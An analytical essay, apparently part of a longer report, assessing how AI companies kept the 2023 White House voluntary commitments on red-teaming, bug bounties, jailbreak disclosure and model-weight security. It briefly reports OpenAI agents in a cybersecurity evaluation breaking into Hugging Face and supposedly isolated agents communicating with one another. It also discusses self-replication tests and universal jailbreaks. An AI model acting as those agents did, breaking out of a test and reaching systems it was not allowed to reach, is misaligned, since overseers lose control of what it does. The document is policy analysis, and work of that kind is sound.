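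Both versions leave out every model that the public could use when the first seven companies signed. Tim Fist, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed this out within days in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). He wrote that the July text did not apply to any system that was only as capable as GPT-4, and probably not to specialised systems either. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also concluded that the promises covered only the next generation of models. The clause did not cover Llama 2, which Meta had released just days before it signed, even though somebody had put a version without its safeguards online within a day.

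In August, the US senator Mark Warner (2023) wrote to the chief executives of all seven companies, asking them to extend the commitments to their less capable models. He argued that these models can lead to the most frequent misuse because more people use them. The White House had chosen which models to cover by how powerful they were. That makes sense for rare and catastrophic risks, such as help with a biological weapon, but less so for fraud or harassment, where a cheap model that millions of people use may do more damage than an expensive one.

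In AGORA's copy of the White House's fact sheet, the companies commit to testing "their AI systems before their release", with no exception for weaker systems. The scope clause that exempts them appears only in the longer document, which OpenAI reprinted on its website as *Moving AI governance forward*.

The White House also left two words in the clause undefined, one of which is "current". If it means July 2023, the July version's threshold stays at GPT-4, and more models exceed it as the technology improves. If it means the day of each new release, the threshold rises whenever any company releases a stronger model, and a company that always stays a few months behind the leader would never have to keep the five pledges. The list of named models suggests that "current" means July 2023. The September version largely avoids this problem because it covers each new flagship model, whatever the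 company's rivals have released.

The meaning of "overall" is harder to settle because the White House named no test or measure of power. Biden's executive order that autumn did use a measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The problem is worst for image generators. The July text compares them with DALL-E 2, but the September text has no separate comparison for them, and it is unclear how to judge whether a new image generator is more powerful "overall" than the same company's best language model.

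Four releases show how much depends on these choices. The table uses the fixed reading of the July text.

| Release | July text | September text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | Covered | Covered |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Microsoft's Phi-4, December 2024 | Doubtful | Covered |
| Apple's first Apple Intelligence models, 2024 | Not covered | Doubtful |

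OpenAI's o1 is the easy case because it was a new flagship model and stronger than GPT-4. The pledges therefore required OpenAI to red-team it, protect its weights, reward people who reported flaws and publish a report on it. Pledge 5 did not apply because o1 produces only text.

Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest and cheapest of three models that Anthropic released together. It was weaker than both GPT-4 and Opus, another of the three, so none of the five pledges applied to it. Anthropic still described all three in one model card, which was more than it had promised.

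The word "overall" is hard to apply to Phi-4. In Microsoft's technical report, this small model beat the much larger GPT-4o on competition maths and graduate-level science questions but did far worse at recalling facts. Phi-4 was clearly better than Microsoft's earlier Phi models, so the September text would have covered it, but Microsoft had signed the July text. Microsoft lost two points under pledge 6 for not publishing information about Phi-4 that it may never have promised to publish.

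Apple's language models were weaker than GPT-4, so the July text would not cover them. Apple had launched them before it signed, so whether the September text covers them depends on whether they already counted as its "current most advanced" models. If they did, that text covered only their successors.

Wang and colleagues chose one flagship per company partly because both versions of the clause refer to leading models, but their method doesn't include checking whether the clause covered each flagship. Of the 26 points that Apple missed, 18 fall under the five pledges with a scope limit. A strict reading of the clause could therefore excuse most of Apple's poor result, though few people who heard the announcement would have guessed that a company could sign the commitments and have so few obligations for its first models.

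### What the hedges do

Even for a model that is clearly covered, much of the language is soft, and it is soft in different ways.

In some phrases, the companies promise only effort. In pledge 2 they would "work toward" sharing information, and in pledge 7 they "commit generally" to a list of aims that includes protecting children and advancing privacy. The weakest verb in the document is "can". Under pledge 2 a company had to set up or join a forum, and the forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information about new threats but doesn't have to. Wang and colleagues still made this an indicator, and nine of the sixteen companies got no point for it.

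Other phrases let the company decide when a promise applies. Companies promised to engage with governments "as appropriate" and to publish their evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". That exception is reasonable, because a report explaining exactly how a model had helped to design a pathogen would be dangerous. But the company alone makes the judgement, and a reader who finds no results can't tell whether the company withheld them out of caution or never ran the test. Pledge 5 covers only systems that a company introduces after developing a watermark. Pledge 3 calls for insider-threat detection that matches how the company protects its other valuable secrets, so a company that is careless with those secrets can keep the pledge while being equally careless with its model weights.

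The White House added more of these conditions in September. Red-teamers now had to consider the five listed risk areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Testing and information sharing had to be consistent with privacy law and with "contractual obligations". The White House also added a sentence to the introduction recognising that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role. The first change is sensible because there is little point in testing whether a simple marketing tool can copy itself. The condition about contracts is more worrying because a company negotiates its own contracts and could narrow its promise by agreeing to keep something confidential.

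For their indicator on risk areas, Wang and colleagues used the July wording, which lacks the September version's "where relevant". This held the eight September signatories to a stricter commitment than the one they had signed, and all eight scored zero. Wang and colleagues should have used the September wording for these companies, though most had published so little about their testing that they might have scored zero anyway.

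Other goals have no amount attached. Companies promised to give "significant attention" to each risk area, build "robust" labelling systems and develop a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" red-teaming regime. A week of testing might or might not satisfy the last of these. The White House had an excuse for this vagueness. It wrote in pledge 1 that the evaluation of AI models was still "an open area of scientific inquiry", and in 2023 nobody could have said with confidence how many testers or hours were enough.

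The pledges leave out some of the most important questions. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, noted that the companies never said how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model, or whether outside experts would test the final version or an earlier one that might still change. A company could therefore keep pledge 1 even if it found a serious danger, published an account of it and released the model the next day.

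Paul Scharre of CNAS found a similar problem in the fact sheet, in which companies promise to release model weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". He called this "a gaping hole", because a company can keep the promise by considering the risks and then publishing the weights anyway, which lets other people remove the safeguards.

Other promises are specific enough that an inspector with access to the company could check them quickly. A watermark must identify the service or model that made the content, and companies must limit access to unreleased model weights to people whose jobs require it.

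### Whether a vague promise can be broken

Critics of the commitments think the loosely worded parts mean very little, because the public learns nothing when a company keeps a promise that almost any action would satisfy. In its commentary *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, the law firm Slaughter and May made this point about red-teaming, which the companies would have done before release anyway.

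Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with the promise to protect children. A company might do this by stopping its model from producing sexual images of children or by monitoring how young children use its chatbot, which are very different kinds of work. The researchers questioned whether commitments this general are meaningful. They also warned that a public promise can make a company seem to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

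However, the vagueness probably made agreement possible. The first seven signatories were competitors who disagreed, above all over whether to publish model weights. Meta published its weights, but most of the others were reluctant to. Ee and O'Brien were not surprised that the companies had reached no consensus on this. Settling the question would have required at least one company to change its business, and it is hard to see why any would have volunteered. Despite their criticism, Wang and colleagues accept that voluntary measures let companies aim for more than minimizing legal risk and use one approach in several countries.

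Defenders can add that people often judge loosely worded promises. An employee who promises to "make an effort" and then never turns up has clearly broken the promise, even if no one has defined effort. The scoring study gives this some support, since its two scorers agreed on most questions, though the ambiguous wording caused many of their disagreements.

The defenders are right that a vague promise can be broken, but usually only by a company that does almost nothing. Under its wording, a signatory with no safety research would have broken pledge 7, while publishing one minor paper would have been enough to keep it. That is a meaningful requirement for a small company starting from scratch, but it did not constrain Google or Microsoft.

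Clearer wording would not have guaranteed better behaviour. Some companies later promised to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds, which is much more definite than anything in the 2023 document. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such promises. The reviewers could point to what had changed because the promises were precise, which would be very hard to do with a promise of "significant attention".

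### Letter, purpose and proof

People who ask whether a company kept a pledge may want to know whether it did what the words require, on a narrow but reasonable reading. They may instead want to know whether it served the pledge's evident purpose, for which the plain language of the fact sheet is a good guide. Or they may want enough public evidence for an outsider to confirm what the company did.

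Much of the disagreement between the reviews comes from their different standards for what counts as keeping a promise. Stein-Perlman told Transformer that most companies were technically compliant, which judges them by the wording of the promises, but he also called their efforts weak, which judges them by the purpose. Fergusson wanted proof that the companies had kept their promises.

Wang and colleagues also required proof, but they wrote some of their criteria with the pledges' purpose in mind. Amazon sold services to businesses that were using AI to develop drugs and save energy, which looks like support for the kind of research described in pledge 8, but it got no point because the services were commercial. Other criteria were stricter than the pledges' wording. For example, the White House had offered two alternatives for bug bounties, and Wang and colleagues made each one a separate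 point.

A company can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Adobe, for example, met only the letter of pledge 2. The pledge required each company to join a forum for developing shared safety standards, and Adobe met that requirement by belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium.

Pledge 2, though, was meant to get companies to warn one another and the government about dangers, and the fact sheet describes it as sharing information "on managing AI risks". Wang and colleagues concluded from public information that the consortium did not circulate sensitive information of this kind. Adobe also worked with other companies in a coalition on content labelling and held an annual forum with government. As far as the researchers could tell, it shared nothing about its models in either place that was not already public. Adobe got one point out of four for the pledge.

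Adobe might have passed on a warning privately, and outsiders couldn't rule that out. It could also argue that a company best known for image-editing software has few dangerous capabilities to report. The sentence about different roles in the September text gives that argument some support.

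## Testing before release and rewards for reporting flaws

Adobe also red-teamed Firefly, its image generator, but got no credit for this under pledge 1. Wang and colleagues gave the point for internal testing only if a company had shown that its tests covered misuse, societal risks and national security, and Adobe had not made clear what its testers looked for. Apple, IBM and Inflection were denied the point for similar reasons. The researchers found evidence of some red-teaming by every one of the sixteen signatories except Palantir. All six companies that replied to Heikkilä for the anniversary review also reported some.

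Even so, the average score on pledge 1 was only 35%. A company could easily do some testing, but it was much harder to show that it had tested for the dangers the White House named. Pledge 4, on rewards for reporting flaws, had almost the same average, 34%, but much of that low score comes from how the researchers divided the pledge.

### What the red teams looked for

The five risk areas in pledge 1 need different tests. The White House was concerned about models that make it easier to develop, acquire or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons. A red team might compare how far a novice gets with the model and with an ordinary search engine. For hacking, testers had to consider whether a model helps people find and exploit software flaws, bearing in mind that defenders need the same skills. Tests of tool use look at what a model does once it can run programs, browse the web or control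 physical equipment. Tests for self-replication check whether a model can set up a working copy of itself. Bias may show up only across thousands of ordinary conversations, so a few weapons experts are unlikely to find it.

A company can therefore do a lot of red-teaming and still miss whole areas. Seven companies earned the point for internal testing, and the table shows what else the researchers found about them.

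| Company | Point for outside testing | Risk areas with too little evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | None |
| Anthropic | Yes | None |
| Google | Yes | Tool use |
| Meta | Yes | Tool use, self-replication |
| Nvidia | Yes | Several, including weapons and hacking |
| Amazon | No | Tool use, self-replication |
| Microsoft | No | Self-replication |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for covering all five areas. OpenAI earned it with the system card for o1, which describes outside testing in every area. The case for Anthropic's point is weaker. In explaining it, Wang and colleagues mention national security, weapons, and trust and safety. Elsewhere they credit Anthropic with tests for hacking and self-replication, but they never mention tool use in their published reasons for its scores, and that gap kept Google from getting the point. Anthropic may well have tested for tool use,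 but based on the published reasons, the difference between Anthropic and Google is smaller than their scores suggest.

Amazon may have deserved a point for external red-teaming that it didn't get. The researchers found "no relevant evidence" of it, but under pledge 6 they noted that Amazon's report on its Nova models described both internal and external red-teaming. The first version of the study also contradicts itself on Salesforce, which gets no points for red-teaming in the chart but gets both the internal and the external point in the list of reasons.

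The researchers scored outside testing more leniently than internal testing. They gave Nvidia, Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI the point for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, the public event at the DEF CON convention in August 2023, a month before the four companies signed the commitments. The flagship Nvidia and Cohere models that the researchers judged came out in 2024, so nobody at the event could have tested them.

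Under pledge 1, companies were to draw on independent experts for all major releases. An event where members of the public try to make older models fail is useful, but it doesn't meet that pledge. If the event is not counted, only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had provided evidence of outside testing that satisfied the researchers. Google had used a small set of independent groups, Anthropic had worked with biosecurity specialists, and OpenAI had set up a standing network of experts.

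Scale AI tests AI models as part of its business and had red-teamed GPT-4 for OpenAI, but the researchers found no description of internal red-teaming for its own product, Donovan.

Missing evidence matters more here than for the security of model weights, because pledge 1 includes a promise to disclose red-teaming and safety procedures. If Amazon tested a covered model for self-replication but never disclosed it, it kept only the testing half of the pledge.

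### Self-replication

Self-replication, one of the five areas, is worth testing for because a company can't easily switch off a copy of its model running on a machine it doesn't know about. To test for this, a red team can give the model access to a server and see whether it obtains its own weights, finds a second machine and starts a copy there.

Stein-Perlman complained in Transformer that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to run such tests, and later findings support this fairly well. Wang and colleagues searched documents published up to five months after the complaint and found no evidence of such tests at Microsoft, Meta or Amazon.

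The evidence is stronger against Meta, which confirmed that it had no specific test for self-replication and pointed instead to its tests of autonomous hacking. Hacking ability is relevant, since a model might have to break into a machine before it could copy itself there, but testing it is a poor substitute for testing replication. A model doesn't need to hack anything if a customer has already given it an account on a cloud service. Meta also publishes the weights of its Llama models, so a Llama model could copy itself without having to steal them, which is one of the harder steps.

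The only evidence against Microsoft is that PyRIT, its published testing framework, leaves out self-replication. Microsoft's red team may still have tested for it in other ways. Phi-4 was also unlikely to be able to copy itself, because it is a small model. However, the July text that Microsoft signed has no exception for such models, and the company could have explained any decision to skip the test in one sentence of Phi-4's technical report.

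### The week before GPT-4o

Coverage does not measure how thorough the tests were. The best-known complaint about thoroughness is the Washington Post's account of the single week of internal tests on GPT-4o. The whistleblower behind it told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process," according to Transformer.

The more than 70 outside experts OpenAI mentioned to the Brennan Center had worked on the same model. Both accounts can be true, because a company can recruit dozens of experts and still leave its own staff too little time to finish their tests or act on the results.

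GPT-4o was stronger than GPT-4, so the scope clause almost certainly covered it. Whether OpenAI broke pledge 1 then depends on what the pledge required before a launch. The White House wrote in its introduction to the commitments that a company should establish that a product is safe before anyone outside can use it. The pledge itself is weaker, because it promises a red-teaming regime "for all major public releases" without setting a deadline for the testing or requiring anyone to read the results before the launch.

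OpenAI probably kept the letter of the pledge. If the whistleblower was right, it did not fulfill the pledge's purpose, because tests that come too late to delay a launch can't protect the model's first users. The claim is specific and comes from inside the company, but it is one side's account of a dispute that outsiders can't examine. The White House could have made such disputes much easier to settle by asking companies to state how long their testers had with each model, which neither pledge 1 nor pledge 6 requires.

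### Two ways to keep pledge 4

Because testers always miss something, the White House also wanted outsiders to have a reason to report the flaws they found. Companies could either establish "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for AI systems within the scope clause or include AI systems in a bug bounty they already had. The White House kept this choice in the September text.

Wang and colleagues scored the two options as separate indicators, worth one point each. When they quoted the pledge for the second indicator, they cut the passage containing "or", which made the options appear to be two requirements. A company that kept its whole promise could therefore get only half the points.

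This happened to Adobe, Amazon, Google and Meta, which had all extended existing programmes to AI. Adobe, for example, had opened its bug bounty to reports about Firefly and about Content Credentials, its labels for digital media. It lost the other point because it "did not establish bounties". Inflection had started a new pilot programme for invited researchers, but it lost a point because it had no older programme to extend to its AI. A new company could avoid that only by setting up a bounty and then expanding it.

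The scores look quite different if either option is enough.

| Signatories | Average in the study | Share that took at least one option |
|---|---|---|
| First seven (July 2023) | 71% | 100% |
| Next eight (September 2023) | 6% | 13% |
| Apple (July 2024) | 0% | 0% |
| All sixteen | 34% | 50% |

The natural reading is this one, and it raises the overall result from 34% to 50%. More importantly, all seven of the first signatories complied, while Adobe was the only one of the nine later signatories that did. The anniversary review gave the first seven companies "more work needed" on this pledge. Since all seven had programmes, Heikkilä must have been judging their quality.

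Some of the zeros are also debatable. Apple had extended its bounty to Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some of its AI requests. The researchers decided that this did not cover AI systems, but a company could reasonably argue that the servers running its AI are part of the system. Cohere had an invitation-only bounty and scored zero because it had published too little about how the bounty worked. Anthropic's programme was also by invitation, but the company had described the programme's aims in more detail. Scale AI's zero is easier to defend because the company had offered prizes for difficult questions, which measure how much an AI model knows and don't reveal unsafe behaviour.

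### What the bounties left out

According to Transformer, the bug bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta in July 2024 excluded jailbreaks and cases where someone got a model to help with misuse. These are among the most obvious examples of the "unsafe behaviors" that the White House mentioned in pledge 4. Stein-Perlman nevertheless thought that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies".

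The wording of the pledge supports that view. The phrase about unsafe behaviours applies only to companies that set up a new programme. Those that extended an old one, as Google and Meta did, promised only to "include AI systems" in it, and old bug bounties mostly covered conventional security. Google and Meta could accept reports of a chatbot leaking another user's data, refuse reports of a chatbot explaining how to make a nerve agent, and still meet the literal terms of the pledge.

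It is harder to tell whether OpenAI complied, because Wang and colleagues disagree with Stein-Perlman about whether its bounty programme covered its models. If Stein-Perlman is right, the programme covered only OpenAI's website and apps, not the weaknesses in AI that the commitment was meant to address. Counting OpenAI as non-compliant would reduce the share of companies that complied from 50% to 44%.

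There is a serious argument for not rewarding reports of jailbreaks. A programmer can usually fix an ordinary security bug, but jailbreaks are often just clever phrasing, with endless variations. A company that paid for each one might spend a lot of money without making its model much safer. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) quotes Google as saying that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree with excluding jailbreaks, because some methods let a company block a whole class of them after seeing a few examples.

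Anthropic had already avoided the difficulty in 2024 by inviting selected researchers and offering them rewards for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. These are rarer than tricks that work once, and much more valuable to know about.

#### Salesforce's claim

Salesforce claimed to be keeping pledge 4 through a bug bounty meant to prevent "AI-powered cyber threats". Taken literally, that phrase refers to attacks on Salesforce that use AI. The pledge is about flaws in a company's own AI. Salesforce had not said that the programme covered those flaws, so the company got no point.

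Salesforce's bounty may still have covered AI. The researchers cite a Salesforce article whose title includes "Building Trusted AI Products", which suggests that the company's hackers did look at AI. But someone who finds a flaw needs to know in advance whether a report is welcome, and a bounty that covers AI without saying so does little to encourage them to report it.

Like Salesforce, other AI vendors have left this open. Piao (2026), in *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features*, sorted 264 AI vendors into those that welcome reports of AI flaws, those whose policies don't mention such flaws, and those that exclude them or provide no way to report them. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) also found that vendors differ widely in whether they acknowledge AI-specific flaws.

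### Whether anyone reads the reports

A bounty is of little use if nobody reads the reports. In February 2024, Adam Jones looked up how each company accepted reports about its AI, sent in test reports to see what happened, and scored the companies out of 20. *How are AI companies doing with their voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting?* (Jones, 2024) covers both ordinary security holes and "model vulnerabilities", which include jailbreaks, bias and the potential for misuse.

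Most companies did badly. A company that listed an email address and answered its messages would have scored 17, enough for a place in the top five. Jones found that companies handled ordinary security reports much better than reports about models, and that companies with a single process for both did better overall. He could find every company's press contact within minutes, so the companies were clearly able to publish an address that people could find.

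His results don't match those of the scoring study.

| Company | Jones's score out of 20 | Points for pledge 4 out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 20 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 20 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 13 | 2 |
| Cohere | 12 | 0 |
| Adobe | 6 | 1 |
| Amazon | 6 | 1 |
| IBM | 5 | 0 |

Part of the difference is timing, since Wang and colleagues counted documents from the following ten months, when Anthropic, for example, expanded its bounty. But the two reviews also measured different things. Nvidia had what Jones considered an exceptionally clear and easy way to report a problem with a model, but Wang and colleagues found no bounty. Nvidia had therefore not kept pledge 4, which is about rewards, though it had done much of what the pledge was meant to achieve. Adobe kept the pledge on the more natural reading, but Jones gave the company only 6.

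Jones also tested companies against promises that some of them had made to the British government, which had asked for clear, user-friendly and public ways to report model vulnerabilities. That request describes what a researcher needs better than the American text, which concentrates on the incentive to report. His method is also stronger in one respect than the scoring study and the anniversary review, because a company can't pass his test by describing its process well.

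### Legal risk for outside researchers

A researcher who tries to make a chatbot explain bomb-making is usually breaking the company's usage rules. The company might close the researcher's account or even take legal action. Security researchers have long faced the same problem with ordinary software. In response, many companies offer a safe harbour, a written promise not to pursue people who test in good faith and report what they find.

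Pledge 4 doesn't mention legal protection, but the British government asked companies to let security researchers report vulnerabilities and "receive legal safe harbour for doing so". Without such protection, a bounty can be misleading, because the company offers to pay for findings from research that its own terms forbid.

Wang and colleagues link the low scores on pledge 4 to this problem. They cite *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and others, which found company policies on bounties and outside research unclear and uneven, and argued that these policies suppress reporting. A few signatories did better. Microsoft's bounty for Copilot, its AI assistant, came with a safe harbour policy. Cohere got no points for pledge 4 but explicitly allowed researchers to stress-test and attack its models, and some researchers would value that permission more than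 a small reward.

A year later, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) found that many researchers still did not report the flaws they discovered, or told only one developer when the same flaw affected several. It proposed a standard report form, legal wording that companies could copy into their policies, bounties designed for AI flaws, and a central organisation to pass reports on to everyone affected. None of these would be expensive for companies the size of Google or Microsoft.

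### Testing and bounties by 2026

Companies have since written down much more about their testing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Cohere, that had published policies by 2025 on how they would evaluate their models for severe risks. Half of the sixteen signatories of the 2023 commitments were not on the list, although several of those don't build frontier models.

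In June 2026 OpenAI said it would let federal agencies assess its most advanced models before release. It would do so under a voluntary framework that President Trump had created by executive order three days earlier (Tech Jacks Solutions, *OpenAI Commits to Pre-Release Federal Model Review Under June 2 Executive Order*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements with the US AI Safety Institute under Biden.

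Private organisations also test models before release, including FAR.AI, a non-profit run by Adam Gleave that works for many of the leading developers. In their 2026 article, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the experience as uneven. The companies listen, but they argue about how serious a finding is, decide for themselves when to fix it and don't guarantee that they will. Ee and O'Brien had already pointed out in 2023 that the companies had never said how red-teaming results would affect a release.

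The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also gave low grades for risk assessment in summer 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind got a C+, which stands for tests of uneven quality and "little external input", and Meta got a D+. These are poor results three years after the companies promised to bring in independent experts, the part of pledge 1 that was supposed to stop them from assessing their own work.

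Testing can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another. Pledge 1 does not address how securely companies must run their tests.

#### What bounties cover now

OpenAI and Anthropic have moved well ahead of the other large signatories on bounties. Both now pay for reports of jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found no other leading developer with a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind and Meta still explicitly excluded jailbreaks, as Google and Meta had in 2024.

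Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and mark it as unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and cannot explain how the jailbreak works. This is inadequate for reporting a method that reliably extracts instructions for a chemical weapon, though it may be enough for a rude reply.

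Companies still need people to report flaws. One study found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that anyone could look up. The developers had presumably tested all four models before release.

A serious drawback of the paid programmes, though, is that researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company then grades their submissions by criteria they can't see. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, findings and communications. Anthropic's forbids participants from revealing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed them.

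Some secrecy is sensible, because a working jailbreak for weapons information is dangerous until the company has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to secrecy without an end date. In ordinary computer security, researchers traditionally kept quiet for a few months while the company fixed the flaw, and could warn other affected firms in the meantime. The AI companies' agreements leave it unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on both ChatGPT and Claude may tell both developers. Both writers have a stake in this, since Gleave's organisation tests models and Barton-Cooper has had trouble reporting jailbreaks, but they quote the companies' own terms.

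Anthropic has shown that a more open arrangement is possible. After the US government reportedly cut off access to its Claude Fable 5 model over an alleged jailbreak for hacking, the company opened a separate programme for reporting such jailbreaks. Anyone can submit one without signing an agreement, report it to other affected companies, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing, so it would not satisfy pledge 4 by itself. But it would probably do more to get a dangerous flaw fixed at every affected company than a paid programme whose participants can't warn anyone else.

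## Protecting model weights from theft

OpenAI and Anthropic can block a jailbreak once they know about it, because people use ChatGPT and Claude through the companies' servers. If someone steals a model's weights, the companies can't block jailbreaks on the stolen copies or get those copies back.

Stealing a model is also far cheaper than building one. RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already has the weights needs computers to run them, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per 750 words. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the basic design that engineers choose before training, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

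RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cites a Meta model that appeared online in March 2023, four months before Meta signed the commitments, and a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in January 2024.

Model weights are easier to guard than some other secrets. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, but the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so a company has a chance of noticing when someone copies them.

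Pledge 3 calls for a secure environment, restricted access and a programme to detect insider threats. The White House applied this only to "proprietary and unreleased model weights". "Unreleased" has to refer to the weights, not the model, because a company can sell access to a model while keeping its weights secret, as OpenAI does with o1. If the word referred to the model, the promise would lapse at launch, even though the weights would be just as valuable to a thief.

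### What the companies disclosed

For each of the three parts of the pledge, Wang and colleagues required evidence specifically about weights. General descriptions of cloud security did not count, nor did limits on access to data and code. Only five companies earned any points.

| Company | Secure environment | Insider-threat programme | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
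| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | No | Yes |

The other eleven scored zero, leaving aside the points that Palantir received automatically.

OpenAI had described secure research environments and a service called AccessManager, which controls who inside the company can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Microsoft had security controls for specific models and logged access requests to spot unusual ones. Amazon had explained how it protects weights on its cloud service.

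Anthropic got its point for insider threats because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out planned safeguards for increasingly capable models, refers to an insider-risk programme. OpenAI scored zero, though it may have been building such a programme too. The researchers cite a 2024 article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees", but under their rules they could not award points for press reports.

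The scores for restricted access are the least consistent. Google got the point for limiting access to staff with a business need, but the evidence was a document about how it protects its production services in general. Cohere described similar limits on access to its cloud infrastructure and "other sensitive tools", but got no point because cloud infrastructure is not the same as model weights.

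Anthropic missed the same point because its policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically say that they restricted access to weights. Yet the researchers had already credited Anthropic, under the secure environment indicator, with using "two-party controls" to protect its weights. These controls restrict access by preventing anyone from acting alone. On the published evidence, Anthropic had a better claim to this point than Google and probably deserved full marks for the pledge.

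Meta said it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it had begun. The published reason for its score of zero on restricted access repeats the sentence about insider threats, apparently by mistake, so readers can't tell what the researchers found about access.

In the anniversary review, Heikkilä had graded the companies "good" on this pledge. Her grade conflicts with the scoring study's results partly because she assessed only the first seven signatories. Those seven average 38% on pledge 3 in the study, while the nine later signatories earned no points except the ones Palantir received automatically. Heikkilä could also give credit for security measures that companies described to her but had not published.

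### Why so many companies scored zero

Some companies had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues gave Palantir automatic points for this reason but did not give them to Scale AI, although they judged both companies on a product rather than a model.

Other companies publish their weights on purpose. The researchers judged Meta on Llama 3.3, IBM on Granite 3.0, Nvidia on Nemotron-4 340B and Stability AI on Stable Diffusion 3.5, all models whose weights anyone can download. RAND points out that guarding particular copies of a public model has no value. Pledge 3 did not apply to these weights once the companies published them.

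The promise could still apply before publication, when a leak would have released the weights without the company's consent, and to any other models kept private. Meta's zero is therefore less worrying than a zero for a company that keeps all its weights secret. But open weights don't explain the low scores overall. Without Palantir and these four companies, the remaining eleven still average only 24%.

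IBM and Nvidia both sell the kind of security services that pledge 3 calls for, but they scored zero because they had not clearly said that they used such protections for their own models. They probably do protect their own models, so these scores are weak evidence of poor security.

#### Secrecy as a defence

A company may also withhold details of its security to avoid helping a thief. RAND's recommendations for defending against state-backed hackers include identifying which details of the security system are sensitive. RAND also accepts that companies cannot responsibly share some information about their defences.

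This is a good reason to withhold details, but not to say nothing. A thief learns very little from knowing that a company has an insider-threat programme, and disclosing it may deter an employee who is tempted to steal. RAND recommends telling staff that the company monitors what they do with the weights.

RAND also argues that companies can't treat the security of their model weights as a purely private matter when a theft could harm the public. Policymakers need a way to judge whether a company's measures would stop an attack. A company could meet much of that need by saying which kinds of attacker it is prepared for and letting a trusted outsider confirm it, while keeping the technical details confidential.

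### How secure is secure enough

The White House asked for an "appropriately secure environment" without saying which attackers it had to keep out. RAND supplied a scale for this the following year, with five security levels and a list of suggested minimum measures for each. Its researchers had interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at leading AI companies, and identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study.

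| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Insider-threat programme, software that makes weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors |
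| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept on a completely isolated network, except when in use |

These levels are benchmarks for security teams, not a formal standard. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist.

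On RAND's scale, pledge 3 is more demanding than its mild wording suggests. Access controls appear at SL1, but an insider-threat programme appears only at SL3. RAND describes insiders as one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2. A company could therefore have sound conventional security, with encrypted weights and guarded data centres, and still break its promise to the White House because it has no insider-threat programme.

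Even an excellent defence against hackers won't stop an employee who has permission to copy the weights, and careful control of the main copy is of little use if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. The missing evidence on insiders is therefore the most worrying gap in the scoring study.

The promise to limit access to staff who need it is harder to judge, because a company could give hundreds of researchers access, explain that all of them needed it for their work, and still comply with the pledge as worded. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company could not secure its weights without drastically cutting the number of people with access, for example to a few dozen. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. As a compromise, RAND suggests letting researchers work with a model through software that prevents them from copying its weights.

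### Security in 2025 and 2026

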